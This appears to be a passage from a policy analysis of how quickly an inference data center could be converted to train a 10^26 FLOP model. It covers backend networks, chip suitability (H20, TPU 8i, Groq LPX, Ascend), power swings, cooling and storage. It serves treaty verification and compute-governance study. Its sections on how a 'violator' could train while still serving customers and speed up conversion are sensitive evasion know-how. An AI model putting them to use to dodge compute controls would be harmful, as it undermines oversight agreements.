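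Servers with eight GPUs depend much more on a backend network. A copy of R1 in training would need at least 15 servers of H100s, so expert traffic has to travel between them. Each of DeepSeek's servers also had one 400-gigabit card for storage, or 50 gigabits per second per GPU. Moving 315 gigabytes at that rate takes 50 seconds, while a normal step takes 20. An owner could rearrange the model to cut this traffic, but that would probably lower utilization.

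### What serving a large model requires

At large inference sites, more than text often leaves the rack. When prefill and decoding run on separate machines, the intermediate results of prefill, called the KV cache, have to cross the network. *ARK* (2026) describes this arrangement as common practice. Its examples include Mooncake, the system behind Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot, and Nvidia's Dynamo software.

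In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, a server with eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 gigabits of KV cache per second from 32,000-token requests. At the same rate per GPU, 72 GPUs doing only prefill would send 67 gigabytes per second. That is half of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure for gradients, which reduces the gap from a factor of 93,000 to a factor of two. Operators therefore usually keep prefill and decoding on one fast network within a single data center.

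AI agents add to this traffic because they return to the same conversation repeatedly. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) explains that at every turn, Mooncake and DeepSeek choose a decoding machine by its current load and send it the entire conversation's cache. In tests with recorded coding sessions on llm-d, another serving system, about half of the cache on the decoding side had come from prefill machines.

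Expert parallelism is the other reason to buy a fast network for inference. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that 400-gigabit links between GPUs would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user, even if computation took no extra time. If all the experts were on the scale-up network of a 72-GPU rack, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. An operator that wants quick replies from a model spread over many servers therefore can't save much by buying slower links between them.

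However, the groups that need these links are small. DeepSeek's prefill groups had four servers and its decoding groups had 18, or 144 GPUs, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes one layout with two pipeline stages of eight GPUs each, and another that spreads the experts over 32 GPUs. Some operators avoid links between servers where they can. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) recommends keeping each prefill job on a single server when serving R1 on Nvidia's H20 chips, and using small expert groups so that a broken GPU affects fewer others.

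Newer designs may also need less backend network capacity. Large racks can keep expert traffic on the scale-up network, and some recent models produce much less KV cache because most of their layers store a fixed amount of data regardless of text length. *Prefill-as-a-Service* finds that 512 H200s doing prefill would send 3.8 terabits per second with MiniMax-M2.5, but only about 0.17 with Ring-2.5-1T, a model of this newer type with a trillion weights. Ordinary Ethernet could carry the smaller flow to another data center. A company building an inference site for such models has less reason to pay for a backend network than DeepSeek had in 2025.

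### Networks in published designs

The main published designs don't separate inference from training. They give every GPU a fast backend connection and leave it to the buyer to decide what to run:

| Design | Backend rate per GPU | GPUs joined at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's H800 cluster | 400 Gbit/s | About 2,000 built, up to 16,384 possible |
| Nvidia DGX SuperPOD unit, GB200 | 400 Gbit/s | 576 |
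| Cisco design for cloud companies, GB300 | 800 Gbit/s | Up to 73,728 |

A SuperPOD unit has eight racks. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes the network between them as non-blocking, so all the GPUs can send at full speed at once. Buyers can connect several units. Colossus 1, now an inference site, matches the SuperPOD's network speed per GPU.

Networks vary among rental clouds. LMSYS ran its DeepSeek system on 96 H100s at Atlas Cloud with experts spread across servers, so the network between those servers was evidently usable. But *SmartGen* (2026) notes that rented machines, such as those on Amazon's EC2, usually have limited network bandwidth, which makes it harder to separate prefill from decoding.

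None of these sources reports how many inference sites have a backend network, or how many GPUs each network connects. Reference designs show what a company can buy, and companies that publish their serving methods are likely to have better networks than most. The evidence is enough to conclude that many sites serving the largest models have fast links between servers, but not to estimate what percentage of the world's inference fleet has them.

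As a middle option, an operator could join every four racks into an island of 288 GPUs with a fast backend network, which is plenty for most serving groups, and connect the islands only through the frontend. For training, the four racks could first add up their gradients among themselves and then send a single total to the other islands, cutting the traffic per rack by a factor of four. Even at 22 gigabits per second per GPU, the exchange for R1 would take 3.4 seconds, short enough to overlap with the backward pass. Such a site could work quite well for training, although it would look unsuitable on a network diagram.

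### Parts for 50,000 GPUs

Suppose the frontend network is too slow and the owner adds a full backend network for 50,000 GB300s. If each GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, which is Epoch AI's figure for the B200, the cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than 30 days at 35 percent utilization.

Cisco lists the backend parts for two large clusters, and the last column scales them to 50,000 GPUs:

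| Part | 36,864 GPUs | 73,728 GPUs | 50,000 GPUs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 4,160 | 7,552 | 5,100–5,600 |
| Optical transceivers | 221,184 | 442,368 | 300,000 |
| Fiber cables | 221,184 | 442,368 | 300,000 |

A transceiver is a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back, so each fiber link needs one at both ends. A third of the transceivers are on links between GPUs and their nearest switches. The rest connect switches to each other in three layers, which are needed for any GPU to reach any other at full speed. A site that already had islands would mainly lack these upper layers, which contain 200,000 transceivers and 2,300 to 2,900 switches.

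The network cards usually don't have to be added, because the GB300's compute trays come with one built in for each GPU. Older servers may have empty slots, and fitting 50,000 cards would then mean shutting down and opening 6,250 servers.

The switches also need space. Each is two rack units high, so at 20 to a rack they would fill 255 to 280 racks, in addition to the 695 racks of GPUs. Cisco's transceivers reach 500 meters, so the owner could put the switches elsewhere in the building if the main hall is full.

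Money is less of a problem. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates the cost of a 400-gigabit network at about $4,400 per GPU with two layers of switches and $7,500 with three. At those rates, a network for 50,000 GPUs would cost between $220 million and $375 million, though 800-gigabit parts and 2026 prices would raise that considerably.

### Cabling and testing

Cisco doesn't give installation times, so the times per task here are assumptions. If routing, cleaning, labeling and plugging in a cable takes 10 minutes, 300,000 cables take 50,000 hours of work, or 25 days for a crew of 250 people at eight hours a day. Mounting the switches, at two hours each, would add five or six days. Installing cards in older servers, at four hours per server, would add another 12 or 13. Several crews working in shifts could go faster until they got in each other's way, and factory-made bundles of fiber would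 reduce the number of separate cables to route.

Technicians then have to find the bad links. If 1 percent of the cables had a dirty connector or went to the wrong port, there would be 3,000 of them. Cisco tested its design by measuring the speed between pairs of machines, running the group exchanges that training uses, and making links and switches fail on purpose. An owner would have to run similar tests before starting a long training run. Much of the speed testing can run automatically while crews cable other rows.

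The owner first has to get the parts. Desmond (2026) reports in *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope* that companies used to waiting 30 to 45 days for infrastructure now face delays of 6, 12 or even 18 months. The shortages affect switches because they need memory chips, which AI companies are buying up. According to Converge Digest, Arista, a leading maker of data center switches, said after its first quarter of 2026 that 52-week lead times were becoming common for key components and that shortages could last one to two years. In August, Cooney (2026) reported signs of improvement in *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*.

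Lasers are the main bottleneck for transceivers. TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025) reports that Nvidia has reserved capacity at the main suppliers of one important type of laser, pushing lead times beyond 2027. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) estimates that demand for lasers from Lumentum, the leading supplier, exceeded its capacity by about 30 percent in 2025, so the company gave priority to key customers. Yole Group also says that strategic customers have reportedly reserved much of the supply. Li (2026) warns in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that a proposed US ban on new Chinese transceivers could worsen the shortage. Equipment that connects distant sites faces similar delays, with typical lead times of 12 to 15 months, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand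 Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026).

An ordinary buyer who ordered a backend network today could therefore easily wait a year for parts that take a month to install. A government could get them sooner. TrendForce expected manufacturers to ship nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 gigabits or more in 2026, and the 300,000 for this network equal less than two days of those shipments. A government could take them from deliveries meant for other data centers, or remove them from a site it didn't plan to use. Large cloud companies receive such parts regularly and could redirect their own. In the laser shortage, suppliers favor the kind of companies that own large inference fleets.

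A converter in a hurry could also save time by building a smaller network than the full reference design. Training R1 with one copy per rack needs far less than 800 gigabits per second per GPU. If technicians connected only one of the four network cards in each compute tray, the rack would still average 200 gigabits per second per GPU and could send its 2.7 terabytes in 1.5 seconds. This network would need roughly 75,000 transceivers and 1,300 to 1,400 switches, which the same crew could install in little more than a week. A much larger model, with each copy spread over several racks, would need more bandwidth between those racks.

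### Regrouping with optical circuit switches

Some operators can change which machines are connected without moving any cables, by using optical circuit switches. In the most common type, tiny mirrors steer light from one fiber straight into another, and tilting a mirror sends the light to a different fiber. An ordinary switch instead converts the light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data and sends the packet out again as light. Changing the connections optically takes milliseconds, but the operator then has to restart the jobs on the machines involved.

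Google builds its TPU pods from blocks of 64 chips, with fibers running from each block to a set of optical circuit switches. Software can keep the blocks separate, so that each serves its own copy of a model, or join many of them into one large group for training. A pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs, introduced in 2025, can join 144 blocks, or 9,216 chips. The switches also let the operator replace a faulty block with a spare one anywhere in the pod.

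The switches can only rearrange fibers that are already installed, so they don't help at a site whose blocks have no outside links. They also can't join more blocks than they have ports for. An Ironwood pod has about 21,000 H100-equivalents, so a 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take five or six pods, which would have to exchange gradients over Google's wider data center network.

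## Which inference chips can train a model

A fast network doesn't help if the chips on it lack the memory, arithmetic or software for training. Commercial inference uses three kinds of chips:

- General accelerators, such as Nvidia's main GPUs, train as well as they serve.
- Inference-tuned chips, such as the H20 that Nvidia made for China, can train a large model, but only with more chips, time or engineering.
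- Inference-only chips, such as those in Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack, can't train a large model in practice.

### Memory for a trillion weights

A group of accelerators serving a model with a trillion 8-bit weights needs 1 terabyte of memory for the weights, plus room for the KV cache. Training the same model takes much more memory, mostly because of the optimizer. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update. Developers usually store both averages in 32 bits, along with a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number.

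| Training state | Bytes per weight | For a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for computing | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 TB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

The 14-terabyte figure in earlier examples excludes gradients. Training also requires storing activations, the results of each layer in the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. Their size depends on the batch. Engineers can save space by discarding most activations and recomputing them later, which requires extra arithmetic.

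In a big cluster, each rack needs less than sixteen times as much memory to train a model as to serve it, because racks that each train a copy of the model can divide the 12 terabytes of optimizer data among themselves. Each rack then updates only its share of the weights and sends the results to the others. With 12 racks, each would hold 4 terabytes of weights and gradients and 1 terabyte of optimizer data. This needs no more network traffic than adding up gradients by the ring method.

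### Arithmetic, number formats and software

Decoding is limited mainly by memory bandwidth, but in training a chip can use each weight for thousands of tokens every time it reads it from memory, so it must do a lot of arithmetic per byte read.

The table below compares five chips on this basis. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA and Tom's Hardware, the H100's from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, the H20's from LMSYS, and the Huawei Ascend 950's from TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct*. The Groq chip's memory figures come from NVIDIA, and its arithmetic figures come from Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*.

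| Chip | Memory | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read | Chips to hold 16 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 17,500 | 22 TB/s | 800 | 56 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 1,979 | 3.35 TB/s | 590 | 200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 144 GB | 1,000 | 4 TB/s | 250 | 112 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 296 | 4 TB/s | 74 | 167 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 1,230 | 150 TB/s | 8 | 32,000 |

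Number formats affect how useful a chip is for training, because operators can serve a model at 4 bits but usually train at 16 or 8. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, performs 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for inference and 35 quadrillion for training. At 16 bits it performs 4 quadrillion, less than a tenth of its 4-bit inference rate.

This also complicates counting in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that the choice of number format seldom matters, because a chip's speed usually doubles when the numbers are half as long. Rubin is an exception, equaling nearly nine H100s at 8 bits but only four at 16. A 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 percent utilization would take about 6,300 Rubin GPUs in 8 bits, but a developer that hasn't learned to train in 8 bits would need about 27,600 to do it in 16.

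Serving a large model already requires fast links between the chips in each group, so software can be a bigger obstacle to training than the links. Programmers have to write and tune the backward pass, which inference never uses, for each type of chip. By the usual rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the backward pass makes up two-thirds of the arithmetic in training.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the Ling Team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes training a language model on five types of accelerators. Some operations needed for mixtures of experts were missing on certain chips or gave inconsistent results. Small differences in rounding also built up over a long run until the same training program produced noticeably different outcomes on different hardware. An owner who discovered such problems only after the order to convert could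 lose weeks or months.

### General accelerators

Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 Rubin GPUs and has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to Wccftech. One rack can hold the training state of a trillion-weight model, with almost 5 terabytes left for activations. Nvidia sells the rack for both training and inference. The previous generation can also do both. Operators serve models on B200 GPUs, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s that pretrains language models.

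Amazon's Trainium chips can handle both training and inference. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists Amazon's Nova Pro as trained on a mixture of Trainium and Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the number of Trainium2 chips at 1.4 million around the start of 2026, each with about two-thirds of an H100's computing power. Anthropic is probably the main user, and Amazon also runs its own services on them.

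Google's Ironwood, the newest TPU that its cloud customers could generally use in mid-November 2026, is another chip for both purposes.

Microsoft has published little about how many of its Maia chips it uses. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but Epoch AI thinks most are older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If each had a tenth of that power, 300,000 would equal 30,000 H100s. Even if those chips could train models, they would add little to a fleet the size of Meta's.

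### The H20 and its training penalty

The H20 is a downgraded version of the H100's generation that Nvidia designed to stay below US export limits, as IFP, an American think tank, explains. Nvidia removed most of the arithmetic but kept plenty of fast memory. At 16 bits, the H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100:

training penalty = 989 / 148 ≈ 6.7

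The example run that takes 67 days on 50,000 H100s would take about 450 days on 50,000 H20s at the same utilization. Finishing in 30 days would require 745,000 H20s in 93,000 servers. If each server failed once a year, a failure would interrupt the run about every six minutes.

The penalty may be somewhat lower in practice. A server of eight H20s has four 400-gigabit backend connections, half the usual number for eight H100s, but less than a sixth of the arithmetic throughput, so it has more than three times as much network bandwidth per operation. A network too slow for H100s might therefore be fast enough for H20s, which would reach higher utilization on it.

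Ant Group's experience is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. One of its five accelerators, identified only as device E, has 96 gigabytes of memory and performs 147 trillion operations per second, nearly the same as an H20. Another matches the H100. The company trained Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion weights, on 9 trillion tokens and found that cheaper hardware cut the cost per trillion tokens from 6.35 million yuan to 5.08 million. At Ant Group's hourly prices, the higher cost implies about 21 percent utilization on the H100-like chip. If the cheaper hardware had been device E alone, the lower cost would imply 36 percent, and the penalty would be about 4 instead of 6.7. But the lower cost is for lower-specification hardware in general, which may have included other chips.

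Ling-Plus used 28.8 billion weights per token, so its training run took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The run shows that weak chips can train a capable model, but not that hundreds of thousands of them can work together.

For serving, the H20 is much closer to the H100. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that one of three chips Nvidia was preparing for China, presumably the H20, would run language models over 20 percent faster than an H100. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 20 percent higher, so this is plausible when decoding is the bottleneck. Real systems may do worse. Ant Group's engineers got about 710 output tokens per second from each H20 when serving DeepSeek-R1, a quarter of what LMSYS got from each H100 with a DeepSeek model. However, the two tests used different software, inputs and latency limits.

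### Google's separate training and inference chips

In April 2026, Google announced its first TPU generation with separate versions for training and inference. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give these specifications:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Large-scale pretraining | Serving and reasoning |
| 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
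| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Chips per pod | 9,600 | Up to 1,152 |

The inference chip has 80 percent of the training chip's arithmetic throughput and a third more memory, so its penalty in training is much smaller than the H20's. It also runs the same JAX and PyTorch code. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run various workloads but that specialization makes each more efficient.

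The networks differ much more. Google's new Virgo network can connect over 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and Google presents it as part of the training system. The 8i's fast links only connect chips within a pod, which has up to 1,024 active chips. If the 8i runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, an 8-bit training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 21 pods to finish in 30 days at 35 percent utilization. Each pod has enough memory to hold the training state of a trillion-weight model many times over, but the pods would have to exchange gradients over whatever data center network connects them. If that network is slow, the owner could make each pod a DiLoCo replica, which would give the run about as many replicas as Covenant-72B had.

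These chips may not be in many data centers yet. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon", along with two later additions. One of these, the TPU 8i Max, is due to have twice the arithmetic throughput of the 8i, which would be about 60 percent more than that of the 8t. The most powerful chip in the generation would then be an inference chip.

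### Huawei's chips in China

Huawei's Ascend chips lose some performance to weaker hardware and possibly more to weaker software. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the Ascend 910C at about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, three-quarters of the H100's rate. In DeepSeek's tests, it reached about 60 percent of the H100's performance. On that basis, a 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 180,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei supplied 650,000 in 2024 and 2025, though many developers shared them.

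Chinese developers have complained that Huawei's programming software is badly documented and prone to crashes. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training, and that Huawei sent engineers to major customers to help adapt training programs. Huawei's own publicly known training runs had used only several thousand chips.

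That was in July 2025, and the software has probably improved since. Huawei has also designed a version of its newer Ascend 950, with 144 gigabytes of memory, for both decoding and training. An owner who had already trained on Ascend chips could convert a site much faster than one who had only served models on them. The first public report of a language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware came in January 2024, with iFlytek's Spark 3.5, so some companies have had almost three years to practice.

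### The Groq 3 LPX rack

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 chips based on technology from the startup Groq. Each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, a very fast on-chip memory, instead of the separate high-bandwidth memory that ordinary accelerators use. The rack performs about 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly the same as 160 H100s, so it has enough computing power to be useful for training.

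Training on Nvidia's Groq LPUs is difficult because a rack has only 128 gigabytes of SRAM. Serving a trillion-weight model from SRAM alone would take eight racks at 8 bits per weight, and holding its training state would take 125. Each rack also has 12 terabytes of DDR5 memory, so two racks could store the training state there. But the chips would have to keep moving weights, gradients and activations between the slower DDR5 and the SRAM, and programmers would have to write a backward pass for hardware that Nvidia sells for inference. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* quotes Nvidia's Ian Buck as calling the chips "optimized strictly" for producing tokens with very little delay.

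Good engineers might be able to get some form of training to work on the Groq chips in LPX racks, but they would seldom have a reason to try, because the site's owner could usually train on Rubin GPUs instead. NVIDIA describes LPX as an extension of the Vera Rubin NVL72, with GPUs and Groq chips jointly computing every layer of the model, so a site with LPX racks usually has Rubin GPUs too.

### How much of the stock can train

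Nobody publishes a count of chips by their suitability for training, but Epoch AI's sales estimates allow a rough one. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, more than half of them that year. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, and its sales in spring 2025 imply another 400,000. Each H20 does so little arithmetic per second that all 1.4 million equal only about 210,000 H100s. Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 add the equivalent of about 710,000 H100s.

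Google's cheaper TPUs, the v5e and v6e, are harder to classify and to count. Epoch AI classes them as optimized for inference, while Google Cloud describes the v6e as suitable for training too. Google spent roughly $7 billion on TPUs in 2024 and $12 billion in 2025. If half went to these two types, Google bought about 1.3 million v5es and 1.5 million v6es. Assuming that a v6e is equivalent to 0.5 to 1 H100s, and that a v5e has less than a quarter of the v6e's computing power, they add 0.9 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

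Inference-only chips are mostly missing from these sales figures. Epoch AI thinks all the chips it doesn't track, including Groq's, Meta's and Microsoft's, probably make up less than 10 percent of global computing power. Some of those chips can train models, so inference-only chips likely make up a few percent.

The last column of the table assumes that every specialized chip serves customers and that inference uses 47 percent of all capacity, McKinsey's share for 2025:

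| Kind of chip | All capacity, end of 2025 | Sold in 2025 | Inference capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75–90% | 70–85% | 50–80% |
| Inference-tuned | 9–14% | 13–21% | 19–30% |
| Inference-only | Under 10% | Under 10% | Up to 21% |

These ranges are rough, and much of the uncertainty comes from the Google estimate. But general accelerators seem to provide at least half of the world's inference capacity. If that share still holds for the 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents now running inference, general accelerators provide at least 7.5 million of them, almost 70 times what a 30-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs.

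Specialized chips will probably become more common. ABI Research expects training and inference to become separate hardware markets. Tom's Hardware reports that MediaTek, which handles the design of Google's TPU 8i, first booked 20,000 wafers of packaging capacity for the program and may need 150,000 by 2027. Google's engineers separate training and inference chips because circuits a job doesn't use still take up chip space and part of the power budget, according to ServeTheHome's coverage of their presentation at a 2026 chip conference.

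Most of this growth seems likely to come from inference-tuned chips rather than inference-only ones. Google markets the 8i for both reinforcement learning and inference. Developers want to use the same software to generate rollouts and update weights, which gives chip makers a commercial reason to keep their chips capable of training. An agreement that banned training would weaken that reason.

### Slower conversion or a better division of labor

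Converting a data center to training can take longer if its chips are specialized for inference. An owner with only H20s needs almost seven times as many chips, an owner of Ascends may have to repair software first, and LPX racks contribute almost nothing to training. If operators replaced general-purpose accelerators with such chips, a fleet with the same inference capacity would have less training capacity.

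But specialized chips can also help a violator by serving its customers while its general accelerators train. Suppose a company serves its customers with 50,000 H100s and 200,000 H20s. If it converted all of them, it would have the equivalent of 80,000 H100s for training and could finish a 10²⁶ run in 42 days, provided it could balance the work between the two types. If it converted only the H100s, the run would take 25 days longer, or 67 days in total, but the H20s could keep serving customers. They would provide half of the company's original serving capacity if each can serve a quarter as much as an H100, as in the DeepSeek tests, or over 80 percent if each is 20 percent faster than an H100. The company would therefore keep much of its revenue, and it would not have to train on a mixed cluster.

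LPX could free general-purpose accelerators in a similar way. NVIDIA projects that adding it to Rubin racks will raise output per megawatt by up to 35 times for trillion-parameter models. That is the manufacturer's best case, and LPX still depends on GPUs to process prompts and do part of the decoding. But even a much smaller gain would let an operator serve the same customers with fewer Rubin racks and train on the rest.

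For most large developers, the division of labor between inference-only chips and general accelerators probably matters more than the lost training ability, because a frontier run needs only a small part of a modern fleet. A 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 110,000 general accelerators. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would have that many unless inference-only chips made up more than 94 percent of it.

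## Power, cooling, moving hardware and commissioning

Even if a site's chips can train a frontier model, the site needs enough power and cooling to run them all at full load for weeks. If it lacks either, its owner has to rebuild part of it or move the chips to a site that has enough of both. Engineers then have to get thousands of servers working reliably as one machine.

### Megawatts for 100,000 accelerators

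*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta fitted 83,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200s into five of its traditional data center buildings, each with about 30 megawatts. According to the paper's calculations, 150 megawatts could supply 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s, along with their servers, networks and storage. That comes to 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 1.7 per GB200, about twice what the GPU alone uses. Cooling and other building equipment add 20 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI.

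| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 100,000 GPUs and their equipment | 139 MW | 174 MW |
| The same, with cooling and other overheads | 167–208 MW | 209–262 MW |
| GPUs for a 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 110,000 | 46,000 |
| Power for that run, without cooling | 153 MW | 80 MW |

The last two rows use Meta's estimate that a GB200 trains 2.4 times as fast as an H100. A GB200 draws more power than an H100, but the same run needs only about half as many megawatts on GB200s.

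Many sites have that much power. The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers total 15.1 gigawatts excluding cooling, an average of 157 megawatts each. They range from under 50 megawatts to 1,246 megawatts at Colossus 2, the largest Epoch AI lists.

Training may draw more power than an inference site's owner planned for, because pretraining uses far more of each chip's arithmetic capacity than decoding does. Meta's cluster can do either job, so Ardestani and colleagues planned its power supply for pretraining. A company that expected only to serve customers might have put more GPUs on the same supply. If all those GPUs started training, circuit breakers could cut their power. One of Meta's power panels can tolerate a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes, but a 40 percent overload trips it in 60 seconds.

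The owner can avoid this by lowering each GPU's power limit, which is a software setting. In Meta's simulations, lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000 reduced its training performance by 5 percent, and lowering it to 900 reduced performance by 12 percent. So if a site had a quarter less power than its GPUs could use, a 67-day run would take about 76 days, a far shorter delay than waiting for a new grid connection.

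### Rack density and liquid cooling

Rack density depends mostly on the chips, although McKinsey's figures of 100 to 200 kilowatts or more for a training rack and 30 to 150 for an inference rack suggest that a converter would need denser racks. Meta built H100 clusters to train its Llama 3 models, and its plans allow 17.7 kilowatts for a rack of 16 H100s, which is below even McKinsey's inference range. Meta's newer GB200s use about 140 kilowatts per group of 72, according to Meta (2025). A rack that already serves customers has power and cooling suited to its chips, though the cooling may be inadequate if every rack in the hall runs at full load for weeks.

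H100s can run on air cooling. When Meta wanted to raise their power to 700 watts, it had no time to change its buildings, so it redesigned the servers and had to validate them again (Meta, 2024). GB200s need liquid cooling, which Meta's older buildings didn't have. Meta put two extra racks beside each rack of GPUs to carry heat from the liquid to the air in the hall. The extra racks use only about 3 percent as much power as the servers but take up two-thirds of the rack positions. A building without liquid cooling can therefore house the latest chips if it has enough floor space.

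Rebuilding the cooling system is much more disruptive. McKinsey puts the cost of retrofitting a site for AI at $20 million to $30 million per megawatt for the largest cloud companies, or $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion for 139 megawatts, and warns that the work may interrupt operations. Colossus 1 probably had such an interruption in autumn 2025, when xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Epoch AI, which estimates capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, lowered its figure for the site from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 in September and didn't restore it until November.

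### Why training makes a site's power swing

During a training step, all the accelerators compute at the same time and then largely wait at the same time while they exchange gradients. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, show that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power in the first phase and close to its idle power in the second. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop at about 80 percent for an H100, within milliseconds. For a cluster of 100,000:

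swing = 100,000 × 700 watts × 80% = 56 megawatts

Power draw rises again when the next step begins. Engineers can reduce the swing by exchanging gradients during the backward pass, but Choukse and colleagues say that most large runs still pause noticeably at the end of each step. Saving a checkpoint causes a longer drop of tens of seconds, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Inference doesn't produce the same pattern because its groups of accelerators work on different requests, so their fluctuations in power mostly cancel out.

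Repeated power swings can damage equipment if they match a natural frequency of the grid. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation came at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines can resonate below 1 cycle per second, neighboring generators at about 1 to 2.5, and turbine shafts at about 7 and above. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations of roughly 200 megawatts across the grid, which stopped only when operators shut the unit down. These oscillations did no serious harm, but a very large training job could cause bigger ones. A sudden start is also a problem because, according to NVIDIA, power plants can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand.

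Operators have three main remedies:

- Filler work. A second program runs pointless calculations on each GPU whenever training pauses. Microsoft's version slowed training by less than 5 percent. Meta's slowed it by less than 3 percent, and engineers can turn it on with a single setting.
- A power floor in the chip. The GB200 can hold its power above a set level and limit how fast it rises or falls. In a simulation with the floor at 90 percent of rated power, training used 10.5 percent more energy.
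- Energy storage in the rack. It charges during pauses and discharges during computation, so it wastes little energy, but someone has to install it in every rack.

Filler work would suit a converter best because it needs no new hardware. *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes using it on Oracle's existing machines. The software needs calibrating for each type of machine, and Oracle says that operators often cap GPU power until they trust a job's power profile. A converter could do the same, starting with a low cap and raising it over several days. Oracle also notes that the GB200's built-in smoothing wears out after one or two years of use, which hardly matters for a two-month run.

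Some utilities set limits that these methods can't meet. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100-megawatt job whose power may vary by only 10 megawatts. The GB200's power floor can't guarantee a range narrower than about 20 percent, so the owner would have to add filler work or storage. A company that broke the limit could face fines or have its power cut. A government could order the utility to accept the swings, but that would put its own grid at risk.

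### Storage for data and checkpoints

Training text takes up little space, and an inference site already has storage for model files. Checkpoints put more load on storage because the cluster has to save them often. For example, a trillion-weight model might have a 14-terabyte checkpoint that the cluster saves after every 10 minutes of training. If all the servers stop and write to a central store at 100 gigabytes per second, each save takes 140 seconds, and the cluster spends almost a fifth of its time saving.

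Engineers can avoid most of this by having each server first write its share to its own drives. With 12,500 servers, each share is only about 1.1 gigabytes and takes about a second to write. The servers can then copy the files to other machines while training continues, in case a server fails. Storage could slow down an unprepared owner, but it seldom requires much construction.

### Moving racks to one hall

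An owner whose chips are scattered among small sites might try to move them into one hall. That hall needs free power, suitable cooling and a backend network before the racks arrive. Few such halls are empty, because companies are short of power. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, a blog post by the investor ambitioncapital, quotes Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella as saying that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. An owner with a finished hall and 150 megawatts to spare would probably have new chips on order to fill it, and using those for training would be easier than dismantling inference sites.

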